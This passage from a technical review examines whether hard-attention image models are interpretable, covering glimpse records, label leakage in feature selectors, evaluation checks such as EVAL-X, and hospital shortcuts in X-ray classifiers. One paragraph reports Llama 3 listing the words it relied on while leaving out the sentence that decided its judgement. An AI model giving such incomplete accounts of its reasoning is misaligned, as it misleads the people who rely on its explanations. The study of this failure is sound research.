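The 29.47% counts only what NASNet received, since the selector had a reduced copy of the whole image. The glimpses also overlapped heavily. Each patch was 113 pixels wide, so six without overlap would have covered about 70% of the picture. The six in the record together cover the area of about two and a half patches.

### Whether the selector's wide view harms interpretability

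The Saccader paper gives two different impressions of how interpretable the model is. When describing the attention network, Elsayed and colleagues write that its wide receptive field "does not impact the interpretability of the model", because each class score still depends on only 77 × 77 pixels. In the conclusion, they write that patch selection "remains difficult to interpret", because the attention network has access to the entire image.

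The two statements are compatible if the claim about the wide view concerns only how the model turns its chosen patches into a label. This step is unusually clear because the label depends on a plain average, so a user can calculate exactly how much each glimpse added to the score for "junco" or "sparrow". RAM doesn't allow this calculation because it merges its glimpses into a single state.

But the choice of patches can decide the outcome. Suppose a photograph contains six patches that look more like a junco and six that look more like a sparrow. The model will answer "junco" if the selector picks the first six and "sparrow" if it picks the others. The record and the average would be accurate in either case, but they wouldn't show why the selector chose those patches. Something in the background could sway that choice, and so decide the label, without appearing in any glimpse. The choice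 of region could even encode the answer by itself, a problem known as leakage.

The admission in the conclusion is therefore the better description of the whole model. Elsayed and colleagues did find that covering the chosen patches sharply reduced a separate network's accuracy. This is evidence that the patches are relevant, but it doesn't explain why the selector chose them over others.

### Choosing features instead of pixels

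Some models apply hard attention to the internal features of an ordinary network after it has processed the whole image. *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention* (Malinowski, Doersch and colleagues, 2018) describes one that answers questions about photographs. ResNet-101 turns the photograph into a 10 × 10 grid of cells, each a vector of 2,048 numbers, and another network turns the question into a vector. After further processing, the model adds the question's vector q to each cell's vector x and computes the length of the result, ‖x + q‖. It keeps only the cells with the greatest lengths, adds those cells together and uses the sum to select an answer.

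Vector length works as a selector because trained networks tend to produce longer vectors where the image contains something relevant. Malinowski and colleagues didn't train for this directly, but they expected the tendency to strengthen because only the kept cells influence the answer, and training should lengthen the vectors that help and shorten those that don't.

They tested the model on VQA-CP v2, a set of questions whose most common answers differ between training and testing, so that a model can't do well by guessing the usual answer. Scores were low, at 27.96% with all 100 cells, 27.94% with 48 and 26.99% with 16. Soft attention reached 26.60%, or 27.77% with added information about position. The best score, 28.65%, came from a version that chose how many cells to keep for each question, 33 on average, and compared the kept cells in pairs.

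Malinowski and colleagues call the result interpretable because the kept cells correspond to the parts of the image that contributed most. The model could discard 84 of its 100 cells and lose only about one percentage point. The discarded parts of the image may have been mostly irrelevant, but the loss would also be small if the 16 remaining cells already contained information from the other 84.

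They could well contain it, because a feature at one location can hold information from a much larger area of the image. More than twenty of ResNet-101's 3 × 3 convolutions work on a grid of about 20 × 20 cells at this image size, and each one extends the receptive field by a cell in every direction. By the last layer, a cell in one corner can depend on pixels in the opposite corner. Brendel and Bethge raise the same objection to methods that pick a region and cut out the matching features from a network's last layer, where information "is still integrated far beyond the proposed image patch".

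Distant pixels matter more in some networks than in others. Brendel and Bethge blanked out patches of an image one at a time and then all together. If the patches act independently, their separate effects on the class score should add up to the combined effect. In VGG-16, an older network, they found little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but they found more in deeper and more accurate networks. A kept cell over a lion's head may therefore reflect mostly the head, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Repainting the grass could change the contents of that cell and so change the answer, even if the model kept the same cells.

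Saccader also chooses among features, but each of its class scores comes from a patch of 77 × 77 pixels, so choosing a feature means choosing that patch. The masked model of Aniraj and colleagues offers a similar guarantee because it removes the unselected patches before information can mix between patches.

### The designs compared

The last column of the table lists what a user would miss if the record showed only the sharp glimpses or, for attention over features, only the highlighted cells.

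| Design | What the selector receives | What the classifier receives | What the record omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sharp glimpses (Harvey and colleagues) | Earlier glimpses and their locations | All the glimpses and their locations | No part of the image that the finished model used |
| RAM with coarse surroundings (Mnih and colleagues) | Earlier glimpses, including the coarse squares | All the glimpses, including the coarse squares | The coarse squares, which can cover most of the image |
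| TNet (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | A reduced copy of the image, then the crops | The reduced copy and the crops | The reduced copy |
| AdaptiveNN (Wang and colleagues) | The glance and earlier fixations | The glance and all the fixations, or the glance alone if the model stops at once | The glance |
| Saccader (Elsayed and colleagues) | Features of all 361 patches | Class scores of the chosen patches | Anything outside the chosen patches that affected the choice |
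| Saccader with NASNet (Elsayed and colleagues) | A reduced copy of the image | Sharp crops of the chosen patches | Anything outside the crops that affected the choice |
| Masked vision transformer (Aniraj and colleagues) | The whole image | The patches that the mask keeps | Anything outside the mask that affected the choice |
| Attention over features (Malinowski and colleagues) | Features of the whole image, combined with the question | The kept cells, combined with the question | Anything elsewhere in the image that affected the choice or the contents of the kept cells |

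## How the choice of region can carry the answer

A selector that receives the whole image, as Saccader's does, can predict the label and encode it in its choice of region. The classifier then only has to learn which label each choice stands for. The record would still list every pixel the classifier received, but those pixels might have little to do with the answer. Leakage is information that the choice of region carries about the label or about the unselected parts of the image.

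### Reading a digit from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) gave an extreme example of this in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They used L2X, an earlier method in which a selector picks a fixed number of features (here, pixels) and a classifier labels the image from those alone. They trained the two parts together on 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits and let the selector pick only one pixel per image. The model classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel.

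The brightness of one pixel isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, but the selector could encode the digit in the pixel's position by picking one position for every 0, another for every 1, and so on. Telling ten digits apart takes 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), and a choice among 784 positions can carry 9.6 bits.

Nobody programmed such a code. Methods of this kind adjust both parts to maximise

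E[ log q(y | selected features) − λR ]

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y, R grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets how heavily they count. (L2X fixes the number of features instead of penalising it.) The objective rewards correct labels from few features, but it doesn't require the values of those features to be informative. A code that both parts share scores as well as real evidence, and usually needs fewer features.

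Jethani and colleagues prove this as a lemma. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and every extra feature adds to the penalty, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input and encodes the label in the position of a single feature, so selecting more would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. Selecting no features can also stand for one of the labels. BASE-X, a jointly trained model that the researchers built for comparison, selected only a few pixels or none for some 1s and 7s. When the label is uncertain, different combinations of features can stand for different probabilities, such as "70% junco, 30% sparrow".

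The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not find. INVASE, another joint method, seemed to train poorly on the digits and picked much the same pixels for all of them.

### Leaving out the feature that decides

Leakage can also hide a feature the selector used, even when everything in the selection is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting which patients with chest pain will die. If a patient has an abnormal level of troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury, a heart scan is the most informative test. If the level is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray might be more useful. A selector that picks the scan for one group and the X-ray for the other has already used the troponin result. The classifier can infer that result from which image it receives, but the record of the selection would include only the image.

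Their second lemma covers such cases. It assumes that the label comes from a decision tree, in which some features, called control-flow features, determine the branch, and a different set at the end of each branch determines the label. The best solution under the penalty leaves out the control-flow features because the selected set already identifies the branch.

One test of this used three artificial datasets with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others matter. A correct selection therefore always includes the eleventh, but the jointly trained models included it between 24% and 62% of the time.

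In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) explain why a joint model can omit such a feature about half the time. These methods usually replace each hidden feature with a zero. The classifier can learn that a zero for the eleventh feature means it is positive, so the selector needs to show the feature only when it is negative. On similar data, they found that INVASE included the feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%.

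A photograph could also have a control-flow feature. Suppose the beak is the best clue to a bird's species at sea and the tail is the best clue in a forest. The background would determine which part the model selects, but the record would show only the beak or the tail.

### Deciding on one cue and showing another

The pixel code works only if the classifier has learned it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe another way to carry the answer that doesn't need a code. In their invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose that "Iran" predicts a negative review more strongly than "disappointed" does in the training data, and that the selector learned from highlights made by people, who would avoid giving a country as their reason. The selector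 could predict "negative" from "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the classifier. The classifier would also predict "negative", and the highlight would look reasonable. But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive.

This is harder to notice than a code, because the selected word is a plausible reason for the label. The same thing could happen with the photograph of junco-like and sparrow-like patches. If the background led the selector to pick the junco-like patches, even a classifier that never trained with this selector would answer "junco".

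Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the pattern of highlighted words reveals the label. They trained a separate network to predict a text model's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For one model whose selector and classifier were trained together, the network was right on 69% of film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. On news articles with four possible topics, it was right on about 41% for the same model and 35% for a model whose selector and classifier were trained separately. The patterns therefore carried some information about the label, though this doesn't prove that the classifiers used it.

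### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give exact definitions. Let S be the selected set of features and x_S their values. A selector has label leakage if, for some selection,

p(y | x_S) ≠ p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

In other words, knowing that this selector chose these features changes the probability of a label beyond what the features' values imply. Feature leakage is the same inequality with the values of the unselected features in place of the label y.

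In one example, the label is the sum of two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The selector shows at most one of them.

| First feature, second feature | What the selector shows | Label, judging by the value alone | Label, given the selector's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First is 1 | 1 or 2, equally likely | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second is 1 | 1 or 2, equally likely | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second is 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 |
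| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0, 1 or 2, with 1 the most likely | 0 |

A classifier that has learned the rule gets every label right, although it receives only three of the eight feature values in the table. Without leakage, it would need both features every time. The selector also has feature leakage. In the top row, the value shown gives no information about the second feature, but the classifier can infer from the rule that it is 1.

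Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. Two inputs with the same values for those features but different probabilities of that selection are therefore enough to prove leakage. For example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) have the same first feature, so a selector that shows only that feature for one of them and never does so for the other has leakage.

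For a photograph, the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues means that repainting everything outside the chosen patches must not change the probability of choosing them. Hard attention by itself guarantees that repainting the withheld pixels can't change the label as long as the selector chooses the same patches. Under the condition, the guarantee no longer depends on that assumption.

This condition is strict. A selector that scans a photograph, finds the bird and passes on the square showing its beak usually violates the condition, because it might have chosen another square if the rest of the picture were different. The choice therefore leaks information about the rest of the picture, though the leak may be harmless and reveal only that no other square looked more useful.

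### Revealing features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues also propose a method that meets the condition, called sequential unmasking without reversion. It begins with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector uses only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop or which features to reveal next. It can't hide a feature again, so the final selection includes every value that influenced it. If the selector could reveal the background and then hide it, the background could influence later choices without appearing in the final selection.

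The first choice must have the same probabilities for every input, since the selector has no values to base it on. The researchers show that if the selector may pick only one feature, and every combination of feature values can occur, a choice without leakage can't depend on the input.

One test of existing methods used a problem with ten binary features, small enough that the best possible accuracy without leakage could be approximated for any number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all exceeded that limit, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet needed only two features for perfect predictions, although the label depended on all ten. Sequential unmasking stayed within the limit.

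The method that avoids leakage was at least as accurate on new data as the other four methods across six artificial datasets, perhaps because a selector that can leak has more ways to overfit its training examples. On small pictures of clothing, the method recognised a pair of trousers from two patches of 3 × 3 pixels and a bag from four, one of which was empty.

### Which glimpse models can leak

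Oosterhuis and colleagues didn't test RAM, Saccader or the other glimpse models, so what follows is an inference from how those models work.

RAM and the model of Harvey and colleagues meet the condition if the record includes everything they sensed. They choose the first glimpse without seeing any of the image and each later glimpse using only earlier ones, much like sequential unmasking. The condition applies only to how the finished model selects regions, so using full images during training doesn't violate it.

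An incomplete record can introduce leakage. If RAM's record shows only the sharp squares, the coarse ones can influence its choices without appearing. AdaptiveNN meets the condition only if its record starts with the glance, because each fixation depends only on the glance and the fixations before it. Withholding the glance from the classifier, as Wang and colleagues did in their test with scattered digits, doesn't remove the risk, because the locations still depend on the glance. In general, if a model uses an overview to choose its glimpses, a record that omits the overview can't rule out leakage.

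Saccader breaks the condition, since its selector receives the features of all 361 patches. There are about 2.9 trillion ways to choose six of 361 locations, ignoring their order, so its choice could also carry about 41 bits of information. Identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits, which a choice of two locations could already carry.

However, Saccader's classifier can't use a code based on location, because it never receives the locations. A patch of blue sky gets the same scores in a corner as in the centre. The remaining risk is that the selector can pick patches whose content favours the label it has already chosen, as in the example of the junco and the sparrow.

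The content of the patches could also become a code for the label, because the last stage of Saccader's training adjusts the whole model together. If the selector chose plain snow only when the bird was a junco, the classifier could learn to predict "junco" from snow. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the equivalent for text, where a selector highlights commas for one label and full stops for another. This kind of code is more limited than one based on location, because the photograph has to contain the right sort of patch.

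The masked model of Aniraj and colleagues may be more prone to this problem. Vision transformers normally add position information to each patch, so the classifier could in principle use the shape of the mask as well as the patches it leaves visible.

None of this shows that these models leak information in a way that affects their answers. One way to test this would be to repaint everything outside the chosen patches and count how often the selector changes its choice and the model changes its label.

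### Checking with a classifier trained on random selections

Jethani and colleagues propose a check called EVAL-X. It trains a new classifier on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the input. The pattern of hidden features then carries no information, so the classifier can learn only from the values that remain. The researchers then give this classifier the features selected by the model under test. If that model's own classifier relied on a code in the pattern of selections, the new one can't use it, and accuracy should fall. The results for handwritten digits were as follows.

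| Model | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

An accuracy of 11.4% is about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The comparison puts L2X at a slight disadvantage, because the EVAL-X classifier was trained on images with roughly half of their 784 pixels and would practically never have received just one. But no classifier could identify 96% of digits from the value of one pixel alone, so the conclusion still holds.

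Smaller drops in accuracy under EVAL-X are harder to interpret. They can occur without any leakage, because the new classifier hasn't adapted to the kind of glimpse the selector usually takes. This mismatch probably also explains why training on random locations gave worse results for Hassler and colleagues, whose model uses earlier glimpses to choose each new one.

EVAL-X can also miss leakage, especially when the selector shows a plausible reason instead of the real one. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took a model's verdict on a film review and selected the words most typical of reviews with that verdict, using nothing else about how the model had reached it. With ten words per review, EVAL-X was still right 83.7% of the time. With 100, it almost exactly matched the original model's 92.5%. EVAL-X can detect words that don't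 support the label, but these words did support it.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score is free of label leakage, and they call such leakage encoding. But when a limit on the number of features makes that score unattainable, a selection that leaks the label can score higher than one that doesn't.

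They demonstrated this on images made of four patches, two of them coloured and two showing a cat or a dog. If the upper coloured patch is blue, the upper animal determines the label, and if it is red, the lower one does. A selector that leaks can use the colour to select only the animal that determines the label. It scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, where higher is better and −0.69 corresponds to guessing. A selector that always selects the lower animal can't leak, but it scored only −0.61.

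Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for how much the choice of region reveals about the label beyond what the selected values reveal. With this correction, called STRIPE-X, the leaking selector's score fell to −0.87, while the other's stayed at −0.61. The penalty is computed using additional trained networks, so errors in those networks can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

They also tried a test that removes the selected patches and retrains a classifier on the rest. The leaking selector scored as high on it as the best selection without leakage. Elsayed and colleagues used a similar test when they covered Saccader's chosen patches, so their test can't rule out leakage either.

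### Training the classifier separately

REAL-X, also by Jethani and colleagues, applies the EVAL-X approach to building models. Its classifier learns from random selections of features, and its selector learns to pick a few features that let the classifier predict well. Because the classifier never adapts to the selector's choices, the two can't develop a code in which the choice of features signals the label.

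REAL-X did much better than the joint methods when they were tested with EVAL-X on chest X-rays. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which doctors can diagnose by comparing the widths of the heart and chest. Every model was at least 73% accurate with its own classifier, and a network that received the whole X-ray reached 78.0%. With EVAL-X, the three jointly trained models fell to between 51.7% and 54.0%, hardly better than guessing, since about half the patients had normal hearts. REAL-X's selections mostly followed the edges of the heart.

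Two radiologists then ranked the four models' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This shows that REAL-X's selections are plausible and contain useful evidence, but the radiologists had no way to judge whether the selections contain everything that influenced the choice of region.

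The selector in REAL-X still receives the whole input, so it can use one cue to make its choice and show another. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch of their images with cats and dogs, it learned to use the colour to select the animal that determined the label, and it did so on every image in the dataset. If both colours and both animals are equally common, a classifier that correctly estimates the label from a dog in the upper patch alone will give "dog" a probability of 75%. Because the selector always picks the animal that determines the label, the classifier's best guess is right every time. A user would see a dog and the label "dog", with nothing to indicate that the colour had determined which animal mattered.

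Leakage without joint training can also happen in language models. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Some reviews used one adjective for the film and another for the reviewer's day, then ended with an instruction to swap them. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film after the swap but not the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the film.

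Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. In their experiments, as in those of Jethani and colleagues, it always selected the control-flow feature. But in those experiments it could select as many features as it needed, with a small penalty for each, whereas Puli and colleagues allowed it only one. Oosterhuis and colleagues also found that it did better than is possible without leakage. Separate training seems to prevent codes that only the model's own classifier can decode, but not leakage in general. Glimpse models usually have a tight limit on what they can select, so the result of Puli and colleagues probably applies better to them.

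### Filling the gaps with random values

The method of Ellinson and colleagues, also called Hide&Seek, trains both parts together but replaces hidden features with values drawn at random from the data instead of zeros, so that the classifier can't easily tell a hidden feature from a real one. On the artificial datasets, it included the control-flow feature in 100% of cases in its median run. On the task of distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, it consistently selected the arcs on the left that turn a 3 into an 8.

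The random values can guarantee that there is no leakage only if they fit the features that remain visible. Such values are hard to produce, so in practice the method draws each one separately, which worked even when the features were strongly correlated. In a large photograph, though, separately drawn pixels would look like static around the selected patches, and a classifier could probably learn to recognise that static.

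Hide&Seek also blends feature values with random ones instead of hiding them completely. It gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1, passes on m times the real value plus (1 − m) times the random one, and counts the feature as important if m is above 0.5. A feature with an m of 0.4 would be missing from the record, even though the classifier had received a weakened version of it. This blending makes the design closer to soft attention than to hard attention. The selector also receives every feature, so the method doesn't meet the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues.

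### Running the model again

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, suggests a much simpler check, rerunning the whole model on the selected features alone to see whether the answer stays the same. In one of her examples, a model responds to the phrase "very good" by selecting only "very" and giving the top score. The check exposes this because the model, given only "very", no longer finds the phrase and returns a neutral score.

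The check would probably miss the case of "Iran" and "disappointed". If "disappointed" were the only word left, the selector would have nothing else to choose and the classifier would still answer "negative". For images, the check can also fail a model unfairly, because a photograph that is blank except for a few patches looks very different from those the model was trained on.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order of the steps. The model first labels the whole input. The selector then finds a part that supports this label, and the model confirms that it gives the same label from that part alone. The selection can't determine the label, because the label comes first. But the selected part is only evidence for a decision based on the whole input, and other parts might have passed the same test. For images, this would give up the guarantee that the withheld pixels never reached the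 classifier, which is the main argument for calling hard attention interpretable.

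## What a region does not say about the reasons for a decision

If a glimpse record is complete and the choice of regions leaks no other information to the classifier, the record lists everything the classifier received. It doesn't show how the classifier used those pixels to choose a label. In most hard-attention models the classifier is a deep network, which is as hard to interpret on one glimpse as on a whole photograph. If a glimpse contains grey fur, the label "husky" might depend on the fur's colour, its texture, or faint blocks left by JPEG compression.

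### Where a model looks and what it does there

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that saliency maps do not show the reasons for a decision. One example compares two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one highlighting the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they do not explain why a model would choose one label over the other.

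Rudin acknowledges that a saliency map can help show which parts of an image a classifier ignores, but the map doesn't show how the classifier uses the other parts. These maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class, and they could look the same for every class even if the model were always wrong. Readers seldom notice this because researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label.

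Rudin allows that a saliency map can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores, and hard attention guarantees this. But it doesn't help explain how the classifier uses the parts it looks at. RAM computes the probabilities of all the labels from one series of glimpses, so the record of glimpses is the same for "husky" as for "flute".

Rudin recommends models whose form is constrained so that people can follow them, and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. Hard attention probably falls near the lightly constrained end, because it constrains what enters the classifier but not what happens inside it. Wan and colleagues distinguish localization interpretability, which divides an image into regions, from semantic interpretability, which breaks a prediction down into concepts. A glimpse record provides only localization interpretability.

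### Shortcuts with a place of their own

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. Chest X-rays contain many shortcuts because hospitals differ in how they take the images and in how ill their patients are.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on X-rays from two of the systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept those from the third, in Indiana, for testing. About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH, so a network could do well just by recognising the hospital.

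The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from its two training hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. It reached 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the combined X-rays by hospital, without using the images, gave 0.861.

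A second experiment varied only how common pneumonia was at each training hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana, because the network had learned to use the hospital an image came from as evidence of pneumonia.

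Another network, trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heatmaps were often brightest in the corner of the image, over the metal token that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether such markers affect a diagnosis. They built COVID-19 detectors as other researchers had, taking X-rays with the disease from one source and X-rays without it from another. One of their training sets combined 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The other set came from a single region of Spain. They report that testing the networks on X-rays from the set they weren't trained on lowered the AUC from 0.992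 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other.

They then swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the healthy patient's X-ray, the network's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the probability from about one in a million to about one half. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect.

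A hard-attention model could expose this kind of shortcut. If the classifier relies on the marker, the selector has to take a glimpse of it, and a radiologist would find a letter R in the record instead of a lung. (A selector that scans the whole image could still use the marker without showing it, through leakage.) A single record may not be enough, since some selectors place their glimpses almost at random. In an account by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where DeGrave and colleagues work, Janizek warns that a system can seem to behave well on a few X-rays and show its problems only over many. Counting how often glimpses land on the corners of several thousand X-rays would probably be more useful than studying records one by one.

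### Shortcuts that overlap the object

Many shortcuts can't be separated from the thing the model is supposed to look at. The network that identified the hospital also made a separate prediction for each of 49 regions of an X-ray. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 regions per image, and never fewer than 21, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. These regions are cells in the network's last layer, so some may have contained information from elsewhere in the image, perhaps even from the token. But Zech and colleagues suggest that image processing and compression could also identify the hospital, and traces of those would be present even in a glimpse of ordinary lung.

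Blur is a similar case. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each check a dataset for one possible shortcut. In COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, they could distinguish X-rays with COVID-19 from the rest by sharpness and by contrast. They could not do so in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. If the positive X-rays are blurrier, every glimpse of them is blurrier too, so a reader has no reason to suspect any particular glimpse.

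Other shortcuts appear right next to the disease. In a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse, and doctors often insert a drain to let the air out. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 in X-rays with a drain and 0.770 in those without. A glimpse could easily include both the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung, and the user couldn't tell which one the classifier had used.

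The gap was much smaller in their own tests of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports, which scored 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without. They advise caution about the result, partly because the drain labels were unreliable. Three of the five X-rays they inspected by eye had a drain despite the label "no drain".

Pedersen and colleagues also attached simple classifiers at 17 points along the network. For pneumothorax in the X-rays with drain labels, the classifiers' confidence stayed low until the later layers, as it had in earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts in one spot. In a comparison of two makes of scanner, it rose early, as it had for artificial noise spread over the whole picture. The scanner result is weak, because one make contributed only four positive cases and its images also had an "R" in the corner. Still, this kind of test can give some evidence about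 the type of cue, which a list of regions can't.

A glimpse can also mislead when it shows real disease. *RoentMod* (2025) argues that models trained to recognise many diseases at once may use one as a stand-in for another that often accompanies it. If a model uses an enlarged heart as evidence of fluid around the lungs, its glimpse of the heart will look medically sensible. The paper tests for this by editing real X-rays with a generative model and checking how the predictions change. *Mask of Truth* (2025) similarly warns that a network detecting glaucoma in photographs of the retina could focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature of it.

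People can't see some of these cues. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally can't do reliably. Their method compares three networks: the model under audit, one trained on the same task with data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. For each network, they rank the regions of the image by average importance over a whole test set. If the audited model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more closely than the balanced model's ranking does, the audited model may be using cues related to sex.

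Engineers could try the same comparison with glimpse records, ranking regions by how often each model selects them. Matching rankings would be a warning sign, but they wouldn't prove that the two models use the same cue.

### Reasons that are not in any one region

Sometimes the reason for a decision is that something is missing. Zech and colleagues describe a network that learns to detect pneumothorax by the tube used to treat it. In an emergency department, it might wrongly clear new patients because they don't have a tube yet. The glimpses would show an ordinary chest and wouldn't indicate that the network was responding to the absence of a tube.

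A label such as "no nodule" depends on the whole lung, since a nodule could be anywhere. For such a label, a complete record of the model's glimpses is useful because it shows which areas the model never checked. If no glimpse covered the top of the left lung, a radiologist knows that the model can't have ruled out a nodule there.

Other decisions depend on comparing distant parts of the image. Doctors commonly call a heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest. A heart 14 centimetres wide is enlarged in a chest 26 centimetres wide (a ratio of 0.54) but not in one 30 centimetres wide (0.47). A classifier could get everything it needs from glimpses of the edges of the heart and the chest, but the reason for its decision would be how the two widths compare. The recorded coordinates of the glimpses therefore matter as much as the pictures, because the widths are measured from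 them.

A model can also use position as a shortcut. In the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues used, the patients' shoulders tended to be at the upper edge of the picture. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose more than 600-fold (log odds from −11.24 to −4.77). The probability was still below 1%, so this change alone wouldn't have altered the diagnosis. But a user who saw a glimpse of a shoulder would have no reason to suspect that its height in the picture mattered.

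### How the model combines its glimpses

How much a user can learn from several glimpses depends on how the model combines them. Saccader averages the class scores from its glimpses. Suppose it takes three glimpses of a bird, and the score for "junco" exceeds the score for "sparrow" by 6 in the first, by 1 in the second and by −1 in the third. The average difference is 2, which gives "junco" a probability of 88% if these are the only two labels. Without the first glimpse, the average would be 0 and the probability 50%. The user can therefore see that the prediction depended on the first glimpse, but not what in that patch produced the difference of 6.

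Because RAM combines its glimpses into a single state, there may be no correct way to divide the credit for a decision among them. Suppose a model has to compare the widths of the heart and the chest. It might give "enlarged" a probability of 50% after seeing either one and 95% after seeing both. Whichever glimpse comes second then appears responsible for the whole increase, although the model needed both.

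Elsayed and colleagues found a related problem in DRAM, which also keeps a recurrent state. Its accuracy fell when it took more glimpses than in training, even though extra glimpses could only add information. Saccader, however, could use more glimpses than it was trained with. In a model like DRAM, a user can't assume that a later glimpse contributed evidence just because it is in the record.

Averaging ignores how the parts fit together, so it can't compare the heart with the chest. A recurrent state can, but then the user loses the simple sum that made each contribution readable.

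### Changes too small to see

A user who sees a beak in a glimpse will naturally assume that the classifier used it as a beak. Adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to change a model's answer, are a good test of this assumption. Some researchers had suggested that models with a fovea would resist such changes, because human sight seems to.

Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 3,906 photographs from ImageNet. They changed each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 255, a change too small for people to notice. One attack, PGD, uses the slope of the classifier's output to find harmful changes. The other, SPSA, uses trial and error instead, with up to 819,200 predictions per photograph.

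| Model | Accuracy on the original images | After SPSA | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| DRAM | 66.6% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| BagNet, with all patches | 72.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, an ordinary network | 76.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

They conclude that hard-attention models are not substantially more robust than ordinary networks. The attacks altered the whole image, so Saccader may sometimes have failed because it picked different patches. But the BagNet, which has no selector, failed almost as badly, so invisible changes to the contents of the patches are enough to cause failure. A record could therefore contain two crops that look identical to a person but lead to different labels.

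These attacks show that what a classifier responds to in a glimpse can be very different from what a person sees there. Someone has to search for the harmful changes, so the attacks don't show that a model will fail on ordinary photographs.

### Models that compare a region with a known example

Some designs try to give a reason along with the region. One is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). To classify birds, the model stores a set of prototypes for each class, each of which is the features of a patch from a training photograph.

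1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of features.
2. The model measures the distance d between each prototype and each cell of the grid, and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A smaller distance gives a higher similarity.
3. It keeps the best match for each prototype.
4. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

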